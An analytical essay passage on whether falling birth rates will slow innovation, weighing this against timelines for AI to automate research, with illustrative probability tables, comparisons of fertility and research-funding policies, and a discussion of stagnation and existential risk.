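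A real halt until 2060 would have to last through eight American presidential elections and apply to China as well. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The closest precedent for a long halt is American nuclear power. Although there was no national ban, utilities ordered almost no new reactors for three decades after the late 1970s because of cost, regulation and public fear. But reactors are large and easy to count, and electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead.

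A pause on new models would have an effect like that of a stall, because existing models would stay in use. The effect would depend heavily on whether AI was doing 10% or 90% of research when the pause began.

#### Hanson's deadline

Hanson warns on Overcoming Bias that policies to slow AI make it less likely to arrive before innovation runs down. He says the same of life extension and artificial wombs. After working out the basic ideas for any of these, people still have to solve countless practical problems, bring down the cost and satisfy regulators, all of which requires an economy that still innovates.

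This is a weak argument against a short pause. Hanson's central estimate leaves 73 years' worth of innovation. The median dates for AI to do most research are between 3 and 16 years away, so a ten-year pause would leave more than 40 years to spare. Other research would continue during the pause, including some that makes AI easier to build later. Hanson considers reaching human-level AI by the deadline "quite a challenge", but that view is much harder to believe after AI's results in 2026.

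The deadline argument also leaves out the reason for slowing AI. If Christiano is right about the risk of a takeover, several years of slower innovation would be a small loss in exchange for a real reduction in that risk.

Hanson has a much better case against a pause that lasts for decades. By 2060, technology growth in the scenario above would be down to about 0.8% a year and still falling. If AI progress slowed as much as technology in general, AI work that takes 15 years at today's pace would take about 30 years starting in 2060. AI developers could reduce the slowdown by attracting a larger share of the remaining researchers, but other fields would lose them. A pause meant to end in 2060 could therefore delay AI for much longer than planned.

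### Are the two processes independent?

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, calls it an amazing coincidence that smart machines are rising just as humanity begins to shrink. The two trends may be related, because rich, educated societies have fewer children and are also the ones that can afford to develop AI.

#### Can population decline delay AI?

A shortage of young workers may lead firms to automate sooner, which would bring AI forward a little. The forum post *Dueling Lines* argues that ageing could instead prevent human-level AI, because AI needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which only a wealthy world with open trade can supply. On this view, if ageing breaks up that trade first, no country could build human-level AI alone, but if AI arrives first, it solves the labour shortage. The post also criticizes AI forecasters for rarely including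 population in their calculations.

Forecasts that end in the 2030s can reasonably leave out population decline. A slowly shrinking workforce is unlikely to stop chip production by then, and there is little evidence that ageing by itself makes countries stop trading.

The link between the demographic slowdown and AI progress becomes important if something else has already delayed AI until the 2050s. By then, economies would be growing slowly and pensions and health care would take more of government budgets, leaving less money for chips and research. A long AI stall and a demographic slowdown would prolong each other, so the worst case is more likely than if the two were independent.

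#### Would AI raise or lower birth rates?

Sumner can imagine birth rates falling further or rising. People with superb entertainment might have even fewer children. Or, if machines did most of the work and made raising children cheaper and more fun, large families might give people's lives meaning.

Wealth alone probably wouldn't raise birth rates. Spears told Greenberg about research comparing women who won a lottery with women who played and lost. The winners did not go on to have more children.

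In Hear This Idea's *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, Spears and the interviewer discuss the possibility that birth rates have fallen everywhere partly because the alternatives to parenthood have become more attractive. Looking after a child who is sick in the night is about as unpleasant as it was a century ago, and the cuddle afterwards is about as nice, but people now have more appealing careers, as well as podcasts and video games. AI will probably improve these alternatives further.

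Lindsey thinks artificial wombs could make people more willing to have children by removing the pain and health risks of pregnancy. Spears is doubtful, and asks people to imagine a button that instantly produces a baby they then have to raise. He suspects too few people would press it to bring the birth rate back up to two children per woman, because most of the work of having a child comes after birth. Robots that could safely look after children would reduce that work, but they are harder to build than better entertainment. AI therefore seems more likely to lower birth rates than to raise them over the next twenty years.

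Neither a baby boom nor longer working lives would add researchers quickly. A baby boom that began in 2040 would produce its first researchers around 2065. Longer working lives would add them sooner. Lindsey imagines treatments for ageing that extend the end of people's prime working years from 54 to 84 or beyond. If researchers could work until 85 instead of 65, the workforce would eventually be 50% larger, enough to offset about 40 years of decline at 1% a year. But such treatments would first need long trials in people, so they are likely to come after AI has taken over most research.

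### The version of the claim that survives

The danger of population decline should be judged by how much essential research still needs people and how fast that share is shrinking, rather than by how fast AI models improve.

More accurately, falling birth rates will seriously slow innovation only if essential research still depends on people well after 2050 and AI is taking over that research too slowly or has stopped taking over more of it. That could happen because AI can't do the remaining tasks, because governments or institutions won't let it, or because a catastrophe has destroyed the machines that did the research.

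## How much weight does the risk deserve under short, medium and long AI timelines?

If AI will probably automate research within about five years, the danger of a demographic slowdown comes almost entirely from the chance that something stops AI. If automation is closer to forty years away, discovery would probably slow noticeably before AI could make up for it. Under either timeline, higher birth rates would do little for innovation this century, because people take almost thirty years from birth to become researchers.

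### Three numbers to multiply

A rough way to weigh the risk is

weight = chance that research still needs people when the slowdown bites × harm if it does × share of that harm that action now would prevent

Research "still needs people" here if the pace of discovery depends heavily on the number of human researchers. A large harm deserves little effort if it's very unlikely, or if action now couldn't reduce it. People writing about population decline usually concentrate on how large the harm would be, and people writing about AI on how likely it is that research will still need people. How much action now would reduce the harm gets much less attention, but it makes a big difference to what governments should do.

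All the inputs below are illustrative. They show how the answer changes with the assumptions, and they aren't forecasts.

### The chance that research still needs people

The simplest assumption is that AI has the same chance of automating research every year until it succeeds. If the median wait is m years, the chance that research still needs people after t years is

2^(−t/m)

A median wait of 5 years until AI automates research corresponds to a 13% chance each year, a median wait of 15 years to 4.5%, and a median wait of 40 years to 1.7%.

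The table applies this to 2060 and 2085. The number of researchers will likely peak around 2060, which is 34 years away, and the UN expects the world's population to peak around 2085. Two of the columns add a 10% chance of an AI stall that lasts beyond 2085.

| Median wait without a stall | Still needs people in 2060 | 2060, with a 10% chance of a stall | Still needs people in 2085 | 2085, with a 10% chance of a stall |
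|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1% | 11% | 0.03% | 10% |
| 15 years | 21% | 29% | 7% | 16% |
| 40 years | 55% | 60% | 36% | 42% |

With short timelines, the weight the risk deserves depends far more on the chance that automation comes very late than on the median forecast. Adding the stall to the 5-year case moves the median only from 5 years to 5.9, but makes research twelve times as likely to still need people in 2060. Two forecasters who both expect automation in "five or six years" could therefore disagree sharply about how much population decline matters. With a 40-year median, the stall hardly changes the weight the risk deserves, because the risk is already large without it.

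Assuming a constant yearly chance of automation is wrong in at least two ways. It makes automation as likely next year as in 2035, although nobody has yet built most of the robot laboratories that experimental science would need. It also leaves out what people would learn if automation didn't arrive. If AI still can't do most research in 2046, the remaining problems are probably hard, and the chance of success in 2047 should be lower than it looked in 2026.

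Suppose there is an 80% chance that the median time to automated research is 5 years and a 20% chance that it is 40 years. The overall median is 6.6 years, but there is a 12% chance that research still needs people in 2060. If twenty years pass without automation, the probability of the 40-year case rises from 20% to 74%. Uncertainty about how hard research is to automate can therefore create a substantial chance of a long delay, even if nothing dramatic ever stops AI.

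The combined estimates given earlier put the median date for automating most desk research at 2033, 7 years away, and most laboratory science at 2042, 16 years away. If the chance of automation is the same every year, there is a 3% chance that most desk research will still not be automated by 2060, and a 23% chance for most laboratory science. The 3% is probably too low because it leaves out the possibility of a lasting stall in AI progress. The 23% is high enough to take seriously, even for someone who expects AI to prove theorems and write all the world's software long before 2060.

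### How bad would it be?

In the earlier scenario, China catches up with the rich countries' research intensity and the rest of the world doubles its own by 2075. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and no help from AI, technology in 2060 would be about 8% below its level under steady growth of 1.25% a year. If the number of researchers keeps falling slowly after 2075, the gap would be about 22% in 2085.

A 22% loss in the level of technology by 2085 would be serious, but technology would still be at about 1.6 times today's level, instead of 2.1 times. The loss would keep growing after that.

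This number is very sensitive to how fast ideas get harder to find. With λ and β both equal to 1, which is closer to what the patent evidence suggests, technology in 2060 would be slightly ahead of where steady growth would have put it, because the number of researchers rises so much before 2050. By 2085 it would be only about 3% behind. Someone who trusts the patent evidence therefore has far less reason to worry about this century, whatever they think of AI.

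Multiplying the 22% loss by the chances for 2085 gives an expected shortfall of 2.2% in the 5-year case with a possible stall, 3.5% in the 15-year case and 9.3% in the 40-year case. Without the stall, the 5-year figure is less than 0.01%.

### What could action now achieve?

A child born in 2027 would start research around 2055, and Weil found that higher fertility first lowers living standards for decades. Geruso and Spears want governments to treat depopulation as a problem, but they call higher birth rates an especially ineffective way to promote progress in the short run, with no benefits for at least a generation. More money for research works sooner. They suggest that the best return in the United States might come from avoiding setbacks such as the health department's cancellation of $500 million in contracts for mRNA vaccine research.

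The difference is large enough to measure with the idea production function. Compare two policies, using the same population scenario:

- *More researchers.* From 2035 onwards, the world has 10% more researchers than it otherwise would, because a larger share of people do research.
- *More births.* From 2027 onwards, the world has 10% more births every year. The extra children are as likely as anyone else to become researchers, start at 28 and work until 66.

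If AI never helps, the extra researchers raise the level of technology by about 1.3% by 2060 and 1.8% by 2085. The extra births raise it by 0.02% by 2060 and 0.45% by 2085. In 2060 only five years' worth of the extra children have started work, and even in 2085 the oldest of them are still in mid-career.

Increasing the number of researchers in 2035 by ten per cent is also a much smaller task than increasing births by ten per cent. It would take about 1.3 million more researchers, compared with about 13 million more babies every year, and no government has a proven way to raise births that much.

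The next table shows these gains multiplied by the chance that research still needs people in 2085, which includes the chance of a stall. The gain counts as zero if AI has automated research by then.

| Median wait without a stall | Chance that research still needs people in 2085 | Expected gain from 10% more researchers | Expected gain from 10% more births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 0.18% | 0.05% |
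| 15 years | 16% | 0.29% | 0.07% |
| 40 years | 42% | 0.78% | 0.19% |

Longer timelines make both policies about four times as valuable, but they don't change which one is better. The comparison understates the value of extra researchers because it leaves out what they discover before AI automates research, which is most of what they would contribute in the short-timeline case.

The comparison also understates the benefit of more births, because a higher research share is a one-time increase, while a lasting rise in fertility keeps adding people after 2085. Geruso and Spears point out that if half the people in a world of 1 billion worked on innovation, they would still produce less than a tenth of the people in a world of 10 billion would, since 500 million is fewer than 1 billion. That is right, but only around one or two people in every thousand do research today, so the share could rise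 a great deal before reaching a limit.

### Is it safe to wait?

By 2041 the world will know much more about AI. If the yearly chance of automation is constant and there is no stall, the probability that research will be automated by then is 88% in the 5-year case, 50% in the 15-year case and 23% in the 40-year case. If a government waited until 2041 to spend heavily on raising births, there is a good chance that innovation would no longer require the extra births.

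Waiting makes surprisingly little difference in this model. If the 10% rise in births began in 2041 instead of 2027, technology in 2085 would be 0.13% higher than without the rise, instead of 0.45% higher. This difference of about 0.3% assumes that AI has not automated research by then.

Low fertility may be harder to reverse by then. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears describe the "low-fertility trap", an idea from the demographer Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues. Once small families are normal, people's preferences, careers and housing adapt to them, and so does politics. Parents of young children become a smaller share of voters and pensioners a larger one, which makes it harder to shift public money towards families.

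Since the generation born in 1950, the average number of children women have over their lives has fallen below 1.9 in 27 of the countries with trustworthy statistics. The average has not risen above 2 again in any of them.

Delay in stopping the decline could also cause a permanent loss. Geruso and Spears suspect that the world may at best stop the decline, without the population ever growing back. In that case, if the population falls by 1.1% a year, stopping the decline twenty years later leaves it 20% smaller from then on. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a research workforce that is permanently 20% smaller eventually leaves technology about 7% lower than it would have been, if AI never takes over research.

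Still, a trap is a reason to act early only if someone knows how to get out of it, and Geruso and Spears say nobody does. They conclude that policies to raise or lower births have rarely, and possibly never, made a large and lasting difference, and that coercive ones have done terrible harm. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland spend about twice as large a share of GDP on family benefits as the United States does, yet in 2019 Sweden and Denmark had the same fertility rate as the US, 1.70, and Norway and Finland had lower ones.

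They recommend studying why fertility is falling and what might change it. They compare depopulation today with climate change in the 1960s, when scientists knew that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but couldn't have designed today's energy policies. Such research is a sensible middle course under any AI timeline. It costs very little compared with paying for millions of births, and it makes waiting to act much safer because governments would have findings to use in 2041 if AI has fallen short by then.

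### A race that lasts for centuries

*With a Whimper* mainly covers a much longer period than the tables do. If fertility throughout the world settled at 1.66, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion people have been born so far, which would be about four-fifths of everyone who will ever live. Annual births, now roughly 130 million, would drop below 10 million around 2445. They would reach that point around 2660 at South America's rate of 1.8, and around 2280 at East Asia's rate of 1.2.

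Geruso and Spears accept that technology might make all this irrelevant. Robots might help to raise children, or non-human minds might do the living that matters in the distant future. But they ask whether anyone should be confident that this will happen within 300 years, before the number of scientists has spiralled downwards. They write that "Depopulation could win the race", and stress the word "could".

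Because population decline plays out over centuries, AI has more time to automate research first. Even with a median wait of 40 years, a constant yearly chance leaves only about a 0.5% chance that AI hasn't automated research after 300 years. Population decline would therefore slow innovation first only if permanent technical failure, a permanent ban or a collapse of civilisation prevented that automation for centuries. A 10% chance that AI progress stalls until 2085 doesn't imply a 10% chance that it stalls until 2326, because progress could resume in between.

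Assuming a constant yearly chance of solving AI's remaining problems may be too optimistic over such a long period, because that chance would fall if research slowed drastically. But whether AI automates research before population decline slows innovation would be decided mostly in the next several decades, while the world still has millions of researchers and enormous stocks of chips.

Fertility also has to stay low for the whole period. Geruso and Spears cite a projection by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance that world fertility will still be below replacement in 2300. Projections that far ahead can't allow for technologies nobody has invented, so 90% seems too confident. Even if 90% is right, it has to be multiplied by the much smaller chance that AI fails to automate research for centuries.

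None of this makes the risk zero, and the loss would be enormous. Geruso and Spears give the example of an asteroid that will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same however many people there are. If people are equally rich, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion of them raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million. A tiny population would also have fewer specialists, and might be unable to make complicated things like new vaccines.

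### Would stagnation itself be dangerous?

The harm considered so far is slower growth in living standards. The philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* argued that stagnation could also raise the risk of a catastrophe, because humanity might get stuck at a level of technology that isn't safe to stay at. If progress had stopped in the 1920s, people would have had no good replacement for fossil fuels, and would eventually have run out of them or wrecked the climate. If progress stalled a few decades from now, people might be able to engineer pandemics but not stop them.

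According to the *End Notes* of What We Owe The Future, population growth would be a very slow way out of stagnation. A country that restarted it would have to wait hundreds of years to become richer through new technology, so it would need some other motive. The *End Notes* also say that the risk during stagnation comes on top of later risks, because once progress resumes, people still face every dangerous invention that the pause had put off.

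MacAskill also recognised that the argument depends on AI, since a world with human-level AI wouldn't be stagnating. What We Owe The Future treated a 10% chance of such AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050 as plausible. Its estimates of the chance by 2100 included one of only about 20% and another of 60–90%. All these estimates predate the AI systems of the past few years, so someone making the same argument today should give stagnation considerably less weight.

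One reason not to dismiss the risk is that AI could stall at a level where it helps people make weapons but can't do most of the research needed for defence. A shrinking number of human researchers would then have to do that research.

#### Does slower progress reduce risk or increase it?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons to expect faster progress to be safer over the long run, even if new technology creates most of the danger. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety, so growth leads them to reduce the risk sooner.

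The first reason depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose an existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year until people develop some protection. The total risk is 4.9% if that takes 50 years, and 9.5% if progress is half as fast and it takes 100. If the danger instead comes from a single invention that has a 5% chance of ending civilisation when someone builds it, slower progress delays the invention without changing the 5%, unless people use the extra time to prepare.

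Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speeding up growth can increase risk in the short run. According to the abstract of a later version in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a good reason to doubt that stagnation is safe, but it doesn't show that today's growth rate is too low, let alone that more births are the best way to raise it.

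#### Population and the speed of history

Kuruc (2024) asks in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* whether a larger population improves anyone's life at all. If λ = 1, as in the earlier objection to Hanson that measured progress in person-years, a larger population only makes the same history happen in fewer years.

What then matters is how many people will ever live, and that depends on what might eventually end humanity. Kuruc works through several possibilities, which come out as follows when λ is 1:

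| What ends humanity | Effect of a larger population on the number of people who ever live |
|---|---|
| A natural disaster at a fixed date, such as an asteroid | More people live |
| A dangerous invention | No change |
| A small risk from each person alive each year, such as a lone attacker | No change |
| Risks that better technology reduces | More people live |
| Damage from having too many people alive at once | Could be more or fewer |
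| Fertility that stays below replacement | More people live |

The second row undermines the case for growth. If some future invention will destroy civilisation, a larger population reaches it sooner, and if λ is 1, the same number of people will have lived by then. If λ is below 1, a larger population means more people live before that invention, because the rate of discovery rises less than proportionally with population.

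Kuruc thinks the dangerous invention and the lone attacker may be the most realistic cases, because experts consider human-made risks far greater than natural ones. In one large forecasting exercise, specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, of which only 0.004 percentage points came from natural causes. But Kuruc still expects a larger population to increase the number of people who ever live, because it helps in several of the other cases and rarely hurts.

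Once catastrophes are included, slower discovery could therefore do net harm or net good. The shortfalls of 8% and 22% in living standards at given dates are real losses for people who would be alive then, but they aren't necessarily a good measure of the effect on humanity's long-run prospects.

### Where it ranks, and how much insurance to buy

Longtermists, who think improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do, might be expected to make population growth one of their top priorities. Children have children of their own, so the effects of raising fertility look as if they could last forever.

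There is a strong case for ranking this risk well below the top priorities. If the future population is very large, most of its members probably won't owe their existence to twenty-first-century birth rates. They might be digital minds that people can copy, or live in space settlements whose size depends on resources and political decisions. If the future has only ordinary human families, small groups with high fertility may eventually restore growth on their own, although their birth rates have been falling too. Either way, a few more births now would make little difference to the population in a thousand years.

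Each benefit of a larger population can also be pursued more directly. Funders can pay for research to speed up discovery, for food reserves and shelters to help more people survive a nuclear war, and for work on making dangerous technology safe. Raising the birth rate would take thirty years to help with any of these, so it would be surprising if it were the best option.

Short timelines strengthen the case for putting AI safety ahead of population decline. If Christiano is right that the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years, money spent on controlling AI could affect everything that comes afterwards, including whether population matters. Someone who agrees with him could still welcome more public spending on families, but shouldn't take the money from AI safety.

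The remaining argument is for hedging, which means spending money now to be better off if AI progress falls short. A 10% chance of a stall can be worth hedging against, since people insure their houses against much less likely fires, but only if the payoff is large enough. To be worthwhile, a measure that helps only if research still needs people in 2085 has to return at least 10 times its cost in that case under the 5-year timeline with a possible stall, about 6 times under the 15-year timeline and 2.4 times under the 40-year timeline.

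Raising birth rates is not a worthwhile hedge against slower innovation under short AI timelines, and probably not under medium ones. The costs are certain and come first, while the gain in technology is a fraction of a per cent and comes only if AI fails to automate research. The case is closer under long timelines, mainly because the benefits keep growing after 2085, but research funding would still be a better use of the money.

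Other measures are useful whether or not AI stalls, so the case for them barely depends on the insurance argument. Better schools in India and Nigeria help the children who attend them. Easier migration for scientists raises research output within months. More human researchers could also check AI's results and work on its safety, both of which are in short supply when AI progresses rapidly. How much to spend on these measures therefore depends very little on whether the median wait for AI to automate research is 5 years or 15.

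### More people for their own sake

Spears and Geruso believe that additional good lives are valuable in themselves, which doesn't depend on any of these calculations. If they are right, the billions of good lives that low fertility would prevent are a loss even in a world where machines make every discovery.

Kuruc's analysis reaches the same conclusion from the opposite starting point. If we count additional lives as valuable, a larger population is better in almost any model as long as more people live in total, and it hardly matters where ideas come from.

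Some philosophers think we do good by making people happy, but not by creating additional happy people. Others accept that creating happy people does good, but want to count the suffering in the additional lives and of the animals those people would eat.
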